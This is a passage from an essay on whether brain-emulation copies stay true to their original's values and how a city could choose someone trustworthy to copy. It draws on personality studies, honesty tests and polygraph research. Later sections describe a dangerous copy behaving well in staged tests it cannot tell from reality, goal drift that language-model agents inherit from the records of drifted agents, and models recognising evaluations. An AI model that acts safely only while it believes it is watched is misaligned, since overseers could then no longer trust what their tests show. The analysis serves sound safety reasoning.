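The copy may also have come to care about something new. Perhaps it now thinks that a family in a poorer town needs work as much as a family in its own. If Irene would agree after hearing the reasons, most people would call this change moral growth. Or the copy may have broken down and be so confused that it signs whatever arrives first. A breakdown is bad, but it usually shows in everything the copy does.

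The worrying kind of drift is harder to see. The copy thinks clearly and has its facts right, but it no longer cares whether people in the city have work. It prefers the large firm because the paperwork is tidy. Irene would be appalled, but an auditor might never notice, because the copy can still give sensible reasons for its choice.

Copying allows a new test of changes in a copy's values. The city can save the copy on its first day, start the saved version 80 subjective years later, and show it what the older copy does and why. If the saved version agrees, the change was probably learning or growth. The test is imperfect because the older copy knows how to persuade its younger self, and a short briefing can't convey 80 years of experience.

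### How much people change in one lifetime

Psychologists have far more data on personality traits than on values. Most of it concerns the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) and openness to new experience. One way to study change is to track the average score, for example to see whether people worry less at 60 than at 20. Another is to measure rank-order stability, which is how well people keep their places relative to one another. The correlation between scores at two ages is close to 1 if the most conscientious 20-year-olds are also the most conscientious 50-year-olds, and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

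*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in high school and 50 years later. Rank-order stability averaged 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Traits moved by half a standard deviation on average, mostly toward greater maturity. Depending on the trait, 20% to 60% of people changed by more than measurement error could explain.

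The longest follow-up covers 63 years. In about 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 children, then about 14 years old, on six characteristics such as perseverance and self-confidence. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed up 174 of them at 77, when they rated themselves on the same characteristics and someone close to them rated them too. None of the teachers' ratings had a significant positive correlation with the later ones. A more complex model that allowed for differences between raters gave correlations of 0.26 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the result for conscientiousness was just short of statistical significance.

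Damian and colleagues doubt that this shows people's personalities in old age are unrelated to those they had when young. The teachers answered only one question per characteristic, and teachers and 77-year-olds may judge people differently, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had changed. Damian and colleagues' own study used self-reports both times, so it is probably the better guide.

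Both studies began with teenagers, but a city would more likely copy somebody of 50, and adults change less. Harris and colleagues cite a study that tested middle-aged men in 1947 and 99 of them again 30 years later, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.74 between the two tests. But people don't seem to become steadily more fixed as they age. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, pooled data on the rank-order stability of 178,503 people. Stability rose through early life and leveled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after 25.

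Personality traits aren't values, since a conscientious person can work conscientiously for a terrible cause. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) used eight long-running surveys from four countries, with 166,971 participants, to estimate how the average level of 32 characteristics changes between ages 15 and 90. One of them, the importance people give to religion, is closer to a value. It changed least, by 0.97 standard deviations when every rise and fall is added up, compared with 1.91 for conscientiousness. Deep commitments may outlast habits, but averages can hide changes in individuals, because the average stays the same if as many people lose their faith as find it.

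### Asking Irene whether she will change

The city could ask Irene whether she expects to care about the same things in 50 years. She would probably say yes and be too confident. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past decade or would change in the next. They compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older. Forty-year-olds, for example, expected less change than 50-year-olds remembered. People of every age seemed to think they had already become the person they would remain.

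The psychologist Christian Jarrett pointed out soon afterwards, in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), that the study had no data on actual change and relied on people's memories of themselves. If 50-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 40, a gap between predicted and remembered change will appear even when 40-year-olds predict their future perfectly.

Harris and Busseri avoided this problem in 2019 by following the same Americans over time. According to the summary in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020), most people either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and his co-authors replied that Harris and Busseri had studied average trends, not differences between individuals. Life satisfaction is also different from personality or values, so both findings could be right.

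Wright and colleagues offer some evidence for the illusion without relying on memory. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and the Big Five traits were among the seven that people expected to change least. In the survey data, those traits changed about as much as most of the others. But the participants were judging people in general, and they could still be right about how much they themselves would change.

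### Long isolation

A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would spend most of its life away from ordinary people. If it emails a colleague who replies an hour later, it waits 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks. If the colleague is on a two-week holiday, it waits about 38 years.

The evidence on isolation covers much shorter periods. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days from June 2010 to simulate a flight to Mars. One had symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two had no noticeable problems. The crew reported more conflicts with mission control than with one another, so copies may also come into conflict with operators who are slow to answer them.

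Solitary confinement is harsher and sometimes lasts far longer. Psychiatrists have reported hallucinations, panic and self-harm among prisoners held alone, which would count as breakdown rather than drift. Albert Woodfox, who spent more than 40 years in solitary in Louisiana, left prison in 2016 still holding the political principles he had adopted in his twenties, and credited them with keeping him sane. But he was exceptional, and prisoners who break down seldom write memoirs.

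Mars-500 is the closer comparison because copies could have other fast copies for company. But copies get whatever surroundings their operators provide, whereas people stay stable partly because they choose surroundings that suit them. Damian and colleagues mention this tendency to seek out consistent roles and environments, along with genes, as a possible cause of lasting traits. For example, a sociable person finds friends, who keep her sociable.

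### Two ways to extend the curve

Rank-order stability falls as the time between tests grows, and the question for a very old copy is where it ends up. In the simplest model, a person keeps the same fraction of their resemblance to their earlier self in every decade, and new influences unrelated to the old ones supply the rest. If resemblance falls by a tenth per subjective decade, then after n decades it is:

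R(n) = 0.9^n

If a person's resemblance to their original self falls by a tenth each decade, it is about 0.35 after a century and almost zero after a millennium. That rate may be optimistic. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post on Replication Index, a blog about psychological research, discusses 20-year results that imply a stability of just above 0.99 a year once corrected for unreliable measurement, or about 0.90 per decade. But the blog's *Personality over time a historic review* (2021) calculates only 0.96 a year from older and smaller studies, which implies about 0.65 per decade. At that rate, resemblance would be nearly gone after a century (0.65^10 ≈ 0.01).

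The other model gives each person a fixed core, which might come from genes or from early experience that never wears off. If the core accounts for 0.3 of the resemblance and the rest fades by 15% a decade, we get:

R(n) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85^n

The table compares the two.

| Subjective time | No core | Core of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 years | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50 years | 0.59 | 0.61 |
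| 100 years | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 300 years | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00003 | 0.30 |

The models make almost the same predictions over any period for which psychologists have been able to follow people. Telling a correlation of 0.59 from one of 0.61 requires a very precise estimate. With the 1,795 people in the 50-year study, chance alone moves a correlation of 0.6 by up to about 0.03 in either direction, and correcting for measurement error adds more uncertainty. Replication Index also points out that three time points are too few to test the assumptions behind a model of steady decline.

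In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) argue that researchers should study the shape of this decline instead of single correlations. They take a set of results for adults, with an average correlation of 0.65, and draw two curves that fit it equally well, one falling to zero and the other levelling off at about 0.55. They also rearrange the results of 124 long-term samples by age. For neuroticism, the correlation between scores in infancy and later scores drops quickly at first and then stays at roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

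This is good evidence that some core lasts for a few decades, and the 50-year study adds to it. If resemblance fell to 0.65 of its previous value every decade, it would be about 0.12 after 50 years, but Damian and colleagues found 0.31. A core that lasts for decades may still fade over centuries. If it lost 1% of its strength per decade, it would keep 97% after 30 years, and no study could detect the loss. After 1,000 years it would keep 0.99^100 ≈ 37%, so a core of 0.3 would be down to about 0.11.

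The models differ in how long it matters that Irene was the person copied. Suppose she is two standard deviations more honest than average. The best guess for the copy's honesty is then its resemblance to her multiplied by 2. After a century, which takes 36 days at 1,000 times human speed, that is 0.7 standard deviations above average without a core and about 0.9 with one. After a millennium, it is 0.6 with a core, and without one the best guess is the same as for a person picked at random.

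Both models also assume that a very old copy stays within the range of ordinary people, which isn't guaranteed. The average trait moved half a standard deviation in 50 years. At that pace, it would move 10 standard deviations in 1,000 years, further from average than any person has ever been. The pace presumably slows, but no one knows where a mind would settle.

### Which self should decide?

Suppose Irene agreed to give up her authority whenever the council asked, but after 500 subjective years her copy no longer sees why it should. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case much like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he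 makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

Parfit thought the young man's wife could reasonably feel bound by her promise to him, because only he could release her from it and, in a sense, he no longer exists. He also thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees. Shulman quotes Parfit's distinction between psychological connectedness, which is direct links such as memories and intentions, and continuity, which is overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Irene's copy could be strongly connected each day to the copy of the day before and, after 1,000 years, have almost no direct connection to Irene.

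Like the Russian's wife, the city's operators would be holding a promise that an older copy wants them to forget. They may be right to hold the copy to it. But the promise protects whatever the younger self believed, good or bad. The young Russian could have been a fanatic who grew wiser, in which case his wife would be enforcing a mistake.

One answer is that a change counts as an improvement if the earlier self would accept it after thinking it through with better information. Joe Carlsmith argued in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that there are many ways to improve a person's thinking, that they may lead the same person to different values, and that there may be no fact about which of them reveals what that person really cares about. For example, the operators could start 100 copies of the saved version of Irene and present the older copy's reasons to each in a different order.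 If 60 accept the change and 40 are horrified, somebody still has to decide whether it was an improvement.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction, it should spend a long period working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. This is known as the long reflection. Fast copies could do much of this thinking in little calendar time. Salamon makes a similar point about safety research. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb, and a four-year lead would give emulations running at 1,000 times human speed 4,000 subjective years to design precautions.

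But 4,000 years is long enough for the people doing the thinking to stop caring about the question. If there is no lasting core, whoever finishes the project will have no more in common with the people who started it than strangers do. Robin Hanson objected to the long reflection for a different reason in 2021. Preventing every irreversible change for that long would take a government strong enough to stop anyone on Earth from making one, and that government might itself be the worst irreversible change. Copies reflecting for one calendar year would largely avoid Hanson's problem but would make the drift worse.

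### Boredom and rigidity

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a very long life would go wrong whether or not a person changed. His 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Czech play, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to somebody with her character already has. She is cold, bored and indifferent, and in the end refuses another dose. Williams argued that if her character had changed enough to keep life interesting, it isn't clear why the original Elina should care whether the woman she became survived.

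At 1,000 times human speed, 300 subjective years pass in less than four months. If Williams is right, a city could have a bored and indifferent official before the end of its financial year, and indifference to everything is a serious form of drift in somebody who decides which families get housing. But he may be wrong about most people. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures, such as music, food and friendship, don't wear out if one leaves time between them. Irene's copy could also take up new subjects without giving up her concern for the city, as people do in retirement. Her boredom would depend heavily on the work, and approving invoices for three centuries seems more likely to cause it than most work.

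In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts another kind of decline, in which emulated minds grow less flexible with subjective age, just as large computer programs become harder to modify the longer people patch them. An old copy would be very good at its own job but slow to learn a new one, so employers would eventually replace it with a younger copy. This claim is about skills, so it could be true even though rank-order stability hardly rises after 25.

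Rigidity would slow drift if it extended to values, but it would also stop the copy from adapting. For example, Irene's copy might favor local builders because it cares about people who need work. If those builders then replaced their workers with robots, a copy too rigid to notice would keep giving them contracts that no longer helped the people it cares about, even though its values hadn't changed.

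### Going back to a saved state

Shulman proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one from a saved state before its experiences can change its values. Salamon calls this "reboot from disk" and adds that a Big Brother could use it to keep people's goals the way he wanted them.

Resetting a copy erases everything it has learned since the day of the save. Suppose Irene's copy needs two subjective years to learn the contracts job, operators reset it after T years, and its resemblance to her falls by 1% a year. The copy then spends 1 − 2/T of its time on useful work.

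| Years between resets | Time spent on useful work | Lowest resemblance to Irene |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 40 | 95% | 0.67 |

Shulman's paper describes a way to avoid most of this retraining. The operators can take a new snapshot once the copy has learned the job, and start every later copy from there. Irene's copy then needs to be trained only once. The snapshot won't go out of date quickly, because ten subjective years at 1,000 times human speed last less than four days, and the city's contracts will hardly change in that time.

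So for routine work, resets could keep drift small with modest drawbacks. They work badly for research, where each discovery builds on the last. Operators who want copies to spend 4,000 subjective years designing safety measures can't reset them to the beginning every decade. They have to save what the copies have learned, which in a brain means also saving everything else that has changed. If they save a snapshot every ten years and continue from it, the copies will still have drifted for 1,000 years after 100 snapshots. The operators could test each snapshot and discard those whose values had changed, but they would keep the ones whose drift the tests had missed.

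Resets also prevent moral growth. George Washington's views on slavery changed over many years before he signed the will freeing the people he owned in 1799. If someone had saved a copy of him in 1775 and restored it every decade, they would have kept the general who later gave up his command, but also a slaveholder who never wrote that will.

A reset may also harm the copy, even if an earlier version carries on, because on Parfit's view a copy that loses ten years of its life loses most of its connections to those years.

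### Drift in language-model agents

AI agents built on language models already work for hundreds or thousands of steps without supervision, and researchers have begun to measure how far the agents' behavior moves away from the goals their developers gave them, which they call goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a paper from March 2026, cites 2025 research by Arike and others in which agents drifted over long tasks when something in their surroundings pushed them toward a different goal.

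*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer agents in a simulated stock market, where their goal was to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund. The agents held firmly to this goal under pressure. But when they started with a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often continued that agent's behavior.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift in such agents, binding drift and commitment drift. In binding drift, the agent still has its goal and the thing the goal is about, but loses the connection between them. An agent told never to pay a certain supplier might remember that one supplier is off limits but forget which. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the agent is working with, and the agent's errors build up as a result. The paper criticizes the usual practice of reporting drift as one overall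 score, because that score can't show which kind occurred.

Neither is quite value drift. When an agent loses its instructions, that is more like forgetting a task than ceasing to care about it. The language model's parameters also normally stay the same throughout, whereas a person's brain changes with everything that happens to it. The measurements are therefore poor evidence about how fast Irene's copy would drift.

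They are better evidence about Shulman's remedy, because a language-model agent already starts every task from the same saved state. Resetting the agents didn't protect them when they read a record left by an agent that had drifted. A fresh copy of Irene would need notes from the previous copy, such as which builders are reliable and which rules matter in practice. If the previous copy had decided that the rule about competing bids was a waste of time, her notes would probably reflect this, and the fresh copy would have extra reason to trust them because they came from herself.

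*Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents that never drift could be dangerous too, because an agent that keeps losing track of its goals can't easily carry out a long deception. The same is true of people, so if Victor's copies meant to take over the city, a few centuries of drift might stop them.

Somebody outside could read the notes before each handover. At 1,000 times human speed, a reset every ten subjective years would come every 88 hours of calendar time, and a paused copy doesn't experience the wait. If a careful reader took three hours over the notes, the copies would lose about 3% of their working time. The reader would catch a note telling the next copy to ignore competing bids, but would find it harder to notice that a note had left out the rule on competing bids.

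## Can trustworthy people be identified in advance?

Resets and careful readers can keep Irene's copies similar to her, but that only helps if copying her was the right choice. The city has to decide whether to copy her before anyone has seen her with much power. Everything it knows about her comes from years in which she had a boss, an auditor and colleagues who could report her, and her copies may have none of these.

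Most methods of choosing people predict average conduct, such as how often someone lies, steals or cuts corners on ordinary days. The city also needs to predict whether a candidate would betray its trust in the rare event that something enormous came within reach. Suppose one candidate pads his expenses a few times a year but would be horrified to lock the council out of its building, while another has never stolen anything but would lock the council out the first time it looked safe. Any record of their ordinary conduct would favor the wrong candidate.

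Average conduct is also much easier to study. An employee makes thousands of small decisions, so researchers can check a test's predictions against them. Hardly anyone gets the chance to seize a city, so nobody has been able to check whether any test predicts who would do it.

### Who lies for five euros

The questionnaire with the best record measures honesty-humility, one of six traits in a personality model called HEXACO. The trait covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. One question is whether you would steal a million dollars if you knew you could never get caught.

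Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies with 5,002 responses. Participants tossed a coin or rolled a die in private and won a prize, usually €5, if they reported the right result. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but the researchers knew how often people would win by luck. If p is the chance of winning honestly, and d is the share of people who would claim the prize whatever they rolled, then:

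share who claim the prize = d + (1 − d) · p

In one of the studies, p was 25% and 45% of people claimed the prize, so d was (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 27%. Across all 16 studies, the estimate of d was 26%, and it depended heavily on people's honesty-humility scores.

| Honesty-humility score | Estimated chance of lying |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 53.6% |
| One below | 38.1% |
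| One above | 14.8% |
| Two above | 8.5% |

Heck and colleagues found that once they knew a person's honesty-humility score, the other HEXACO traits and the Big Five as a group did not usefully improve predictions of cheating. The link between honesty-humility and cheating was no weaker when at least two weeks separated the questionnaire from the game, which suggests that people were not just trying to be consistent with what they had written about themselves. The odds of lying also fell by about 14% for every ten years of age.

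This kind of honesty seems to last. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2024), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues gave 1,916 people three chances to cheat, up to three years apart. They varied the task, the size of the reward, and whether people cheated for money or to get out of tedious work. In most cases, the same people tended to cheat each time.

So a city can predict average conduct fairly well. But even among people who score two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, about one in 12 would lie for €5. Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which the share of liars barely changed when the prize grew substantially. That suggests people's response to small temptations is some guide to their response to larger ones, though no experiment can offer a prize as large as control of a city. In the Swiss leadership game, honest leaders who gained power got worse by about as much as dishonest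 ones did, so a good score is a better guide to how somebody starts than to how power will change them.

A more practical problem is that the participants had no reason to fake their scores, whereas somebody who hopes to be copied a thousand times does. Psychologists have long tried to catch fakers with lie scales, which ask, for example, whether you have ever said anything unkind, assuming that only a liar would say no. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024) found that people's scores on such scales were unrelated to whether they cheated.

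### Integrity tests at work

Employers have used integrity tests for decades. These ask job applicants about past misconduct and attitudes to things like theft, or measure traits such as dependability. How well they work is disputed, largely because the companies that sell the tests produced much of the evidence.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 results covering 576,460 data points and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, which is high for a hiring test. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) used 104 studies that met stricter standards and found a correlation of 0.15. Studies by the tests' publishers gave 0.27, while other researchers' studies gave 0.12.

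Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that this new analysis used only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge and his colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their criteria. A city that wants honest copies doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it cares more about misconduct than job performance.

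Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted misconduct with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.11 when other people reported it, and 0.15 when it came from the employer's records. Part of the gap probably arises because someone who is frank about stealing on the test is also frank about it in a survey. But employers' records leave out thefts that nobody noticed, so 0.15 may be too low.

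Integrity tests also do worse at predicting narrower kinds of behavior. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report, found that they predict disruptive behavior in general better than theft alone. Betrayal of the whole city is much narrower than theft, and far rarer.

### Screening for malevolence

Another approach is to rule out the worst people rather than look for the best. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (manipulativeness) and sadism. They want tests for these traits that people can't fake, and they think it would be crucial to use them on the first people to have their brains emulated.

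Dark traits predict ordinary misconduct. Hilbig and colleagues found that all four were associated with cheating, almost entirely because of what they have in common. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that Machiavellian and psychopathic employees did their jobs somewhat worse. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis with a similar result. In it, people with stronger psychopathic traits also helped their colleagues less and misbehaved more.

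Employers' usual methods don't seem to keep people with psychopathic tendencies out of leadership. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) analyzed 92 studies in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that people with these tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms wrote that organizations were failing to screen out such people at all, at least among men.

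Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are also the hardest to find. A widely used 20-item checklist for psychopathy puts cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt in one group, and impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals in another. They suspect that someone who scores high on cruelty and low on impulsiveness is more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because the patient person gets promoted instead of ending up in prison. Researchers have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, so they know least about the patient kind.

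A patient, intelligent person can also lie on a questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues and friends, as governments do for top-secret clearances, though a manipulative candidate may have charmed or bribed them. They are more hopeful about brain scans that would show, for example, whether someone enjoys seeing others in pain. But researchers would have to develop these scans on known psychopaths, who are again mostly the ones who got caught. Althaus and Baumann also warn that a government could use such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths. The test they want still doesn't exist, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* repeats their call for better measures.

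Even a perfect test for malevolence would miss many people who would be dangerous with power. Most of the presidents who rewrote their constitutions to stay in office probably took no pleasure in other people's pain. Victor would pass the test too. The test would make the city less likely to end up with a Stalin, but the city still wouldn't know whether a copy would leave when asked.

### What a good test leaves behind

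Suppose that 5% of candidates would be dangerous with great power, and that the city has a test that catches 80% of them and passes 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, 50 are dangerous and 950 aren't. The test passes 10 of the dangerous ones and 855 of the others, so the share of dangerous people among those who pass is:

10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

The test has cut the risk to about a quarter of what it was, but it has excluded 95 harmless people along with 40 dangerous ones.

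For an ordinary employer, a 1.2% chance that someone who passed is dangerous would be excellent. A government that hired a million different people who had passed would get about 11,600 dangerous ones, scattered among 988,400 others who could notice and report them. If it instead made a million copies of one person who had passed, there would be a 1.2% chance that every copy was dangerous, and a million dangerous copies acting together might be able to take over a country.

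The risk also adds up across everyone who makes such a choice. If 50 governments each copied a different person who had passed this test, the chance that at least one of them picked a dangerous person would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0116)^50 ≈ 44%

No existing test is nearly this good. Suppose that dangerousness follows a bell curve, that the worst 5% of people are the dangerous ones, and that a test correlates 0.32 with dangerousness, as integrity tests do with misconduct. If the city sets this test to pass 90% of harmless people, the test will catch only about 27% of dangerous people. About 4% of those who pass will then be dangerous, hardly better than the 5% expected without a test.

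#### Taking only the top scorers

The city has an advantage over an ordinary employer because it needs only one person and can therefore reject nearly everyone. With the same weak test, about 1% of people scoring in the top tenth would be dangerous, and about 0.4% of those in the top hundredth.

Strict screening stops working if some people can fake a perfect score. If 5% of candidates are dangerous and one in ten of those can fake it, the fakers make up 0.5% of all candidates. They all land in the top 1%, so about half of that group is dangerous. A stricter cutoff makes the city more likely to pick one of them.

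A second, different test has the same weakness, because somebody who lied successfully in the first interview will probably lie successfully in the next one. If the tests' mistakes were unrelated, only 0.26% of the people who passed two tests with the 80% and 90% rates would be dangerous.

The best evidence therefore comes from before anyone had a reason to fake it. A questionnaire that Irene filled in as a student, or a wallet she returned at 25, is better evidence than anything she does after the city announces that it is looking for someone to copy.

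### Ten spies among ten thousand

The United States government has faced a similar problem and has had to decide how much to trust a poor test, the polygraph. For years it gave polygraph examinations to employees with access to secrets. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses to an examiner's questions, and the examiner infers from the record whether the person is lying.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy of 0.90 on an index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners can set the polygraph either to catch most of the spies or to accuse few innocent people.

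| | Set to catch most spies | Set to accuse few innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive setting, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the other setting, eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and can point to a clean test. Real polygraphs probably perform worse than this. The median accuracy in laboratory studies was 0.86, and the National Research Council thought accuracy would be lower outside the laboratory. In almost all the studies, examiners asked about one specific event, usually a mock crime, whereas screeners ask questions such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A loyal employee who once said too much at a party may not know the true answer. People can also learn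 to control the responses the machine records, and trained spies have the strongest reason to do so.

Screening applicants is harder still, because the examiners have to guess what someone will do from past behavior that may be quite different. The Council's example is whether having used illegal drugs predicts spying. The city's task would be even harder, because it wants to predict what Irene would do with the police force from how she handled builders' invoices.

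The Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, although they might deter some spies and prompt some confessions. The Energy Department later cut its testing from over 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The Council also worried that an agency with false confidence in its polygraph might relax its other precautions, such as repeating background checks. A city that had spent a fortune on choosing Irene could easily do the same. If it cut its auditors because she had passed every test, it could end up worse off than if it had never tested her.

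### Testing the copies themselves

All of these methods try to infer what a person would do, but with copies, the city could watch what they do. Shulman suggests putting copies made from one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly, to learn where their loyalties lie. Testers can apply what they learn from some of these copies to the rest.

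This gets around a basic limit on testing people. If Irene would accept a certain bribe one time in 1,000, offering it to her once will almost certainly show nothing, and offering it again won't help because she remembers the first time. The city could instead offer it to 3,000 fresh copies. If her true rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, the chance that none of them took it would be at most:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

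3,000 refusals would be good evidence that she would give in less than once in 1,000 tests. Testers could also run her through a whole career, which no laboratory could do with a person. At 1,000 times human speed, 40 subjective years in office take about 15 days, so testers could see how constant flattery and long tenure affect her.

A staged test can even show exactly what a copy would do with real power, provided the copy can't tell the test from the real thing. The stakes would look as large to the copy as those of real power, whereas the Swiss students were playing for a few dollars.

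#### Would the copy know?

Irene knows that careful people test things before they rely on them, so her copy knows it too. Suppose the city runs 3,000 tests before it hands over any real authority. If the tests perfectly imitate real authority, a copy that finds itself in control of the police should think there is a 1 in 3,001 chance that the control is real.

Now suppose the copy is dangerous. It values seizing the city at 100, and being caught trying in a test would cost it 50. If q is the probability that the situation is real, it makes the attempt only when:

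q × 100 > (1 − q) × 50

That is true when q is above one third, so the copy behaves well in all 3,000 tests. The results are a poor guide to its character, because the city learns nothing about what the copy would do if it were sure the power was real. But good staging also restrains the copy when the power is real, because it still can't tell.

The restraint weakens as real opportunities accumulate. Once the city has 1,000 copies in office, and each meets one real opportunity a day, more than 1,500 will have occurred by the end of the second day. A copy that knows this will put q above one third. To prevent that, the city would have to keep staging at least two false opportunities for every real one for as long as the copies hold power.

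If the copy can tell tests from real situations, even this restraint disappears. A dishonest copy doesn't need to be certain that it is no longer being tested. It can behave well until it sees something that testers would find hard to fake, such as months of detailed, consistent news.

Language models can already tell tests from real use to some extent. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real users. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the same kind of index the Council used for polygraphs, while people scored 0.92. The models had been asked to look for tests, which is easier than becoming suspicious unprompted, and most evaluations are much cruder than a staged city would be. But models have become far more capable since then, and a copy of a shrewd person would also be looking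 for clues.

#### Looking inside

Direct inspection might reveal a copy that was only pretending. A polygraph records a few bodily signals, whereas the operators of a brain emulation could record everything in it, but they would still have to know what deceit looks like in Irene's brain. They could ask copies to lie and compare the recordings, but people who lie on instruction have little to fear, which is the Council's objection to mock crimes. A better method would be to let copies steal in a staged situation and then ask them about it. This would give the testers real lies from the person in question, so they wouldn't have to rely on data from prisoners. If no copy of Irene ever steals, though, the testers won't have an example of her lying about theft. For a learned imitator, they would be inspecting a neural network, which may contain nothing that corresponds to a feeling of guilt.

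#### Who else is in the staged city

A staged city needs people in it to be convincing. If other copies play the citizens, a test subject who turns cruel will have real victims, but if simple programs play them, the subject may notice. The test subjects will also have been deceived and tempted, and most of them will be deleted afterwards. Irene might agree to this in advance, but the test can't include people who refuse, and the right person to choose may be one of them.

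The value of these tests also depends on the intentions of whoever runs them. A mayor who wanted to stay in power could use the same 3,000 runs to find out who would storm the council for him.

### Other ways to choose

#### By lot

A lottery doesn't favor the people who fight hardest for the job. Althaus and Baumann point out that if a society picks its office-holders at random or lets them inherit their posts, it should expect the same share of malevolent people in office as among everybody else. If competition favors the ruthless, a lottery would be an improvement on it, but a good selection procedure could do better than either.

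Nobody can win a lottery by campaigning or pretending to be trustworthy, and a plotter can't use one to install a friend. But a lottery is a poor way to pick a single person to copy, because in the example above the chance of picking a dangerous person would still be 5%. Lotteries are safer when they pick many people. Among 500 people chosen by lot, about 25 would be dangerous, and the chance of a dangerous majority would be practically zero.

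#### People who don't want the job

Irene has turned down two promotions, which seems to suggest that she is trustworthy, though the evidence for this is indirect. Kim and Guinote found that dominant people lied more and were overrepresented in powerful jobs, so passing over people who push themselves forward should exclude some liars. But the link was weak, and people may also turn down promotions because they dislike meetings, are lazy, or fear failing in public. People with these motives might still hold on to power once they had it.

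Reluctance is also easy to fake. If the city announces that it will copy only people who don't want to be copied, ambitious people will pretend to be reluctant. Irene's refusals count for more because she made them when refusing could only cost her money. But if the city chose her, it would be making a thousand copies of her to do a job she has twice said she doesn't want. The copies might do it badly or ask to stop.

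#### Several people

The city can also copy different people and require all of them to agree before anything irreversible happens. Copies of one person can't check one another, but with different people the separate risks are multiplied together, as they were for the city's five posts. The table gives the chance that everyone whose agreement is needed is dangerous, using the same 5% and test as before.

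| Who has to agree | Chance that all of them are dangerous |
|---|---|
| One person chosen by lot | 5% |
| One person who passed the test | 1.2% |
| Two people chosen by lot | 0.25% |
| Two people who passed the test | 0.013% |
| Three people chosen by lot | 0.0125% |

Adding a second person chosen at random improves safety more than screening the first with a test far better than any that exists. Three people chosen at random are about as safe as two who have passed such a test.

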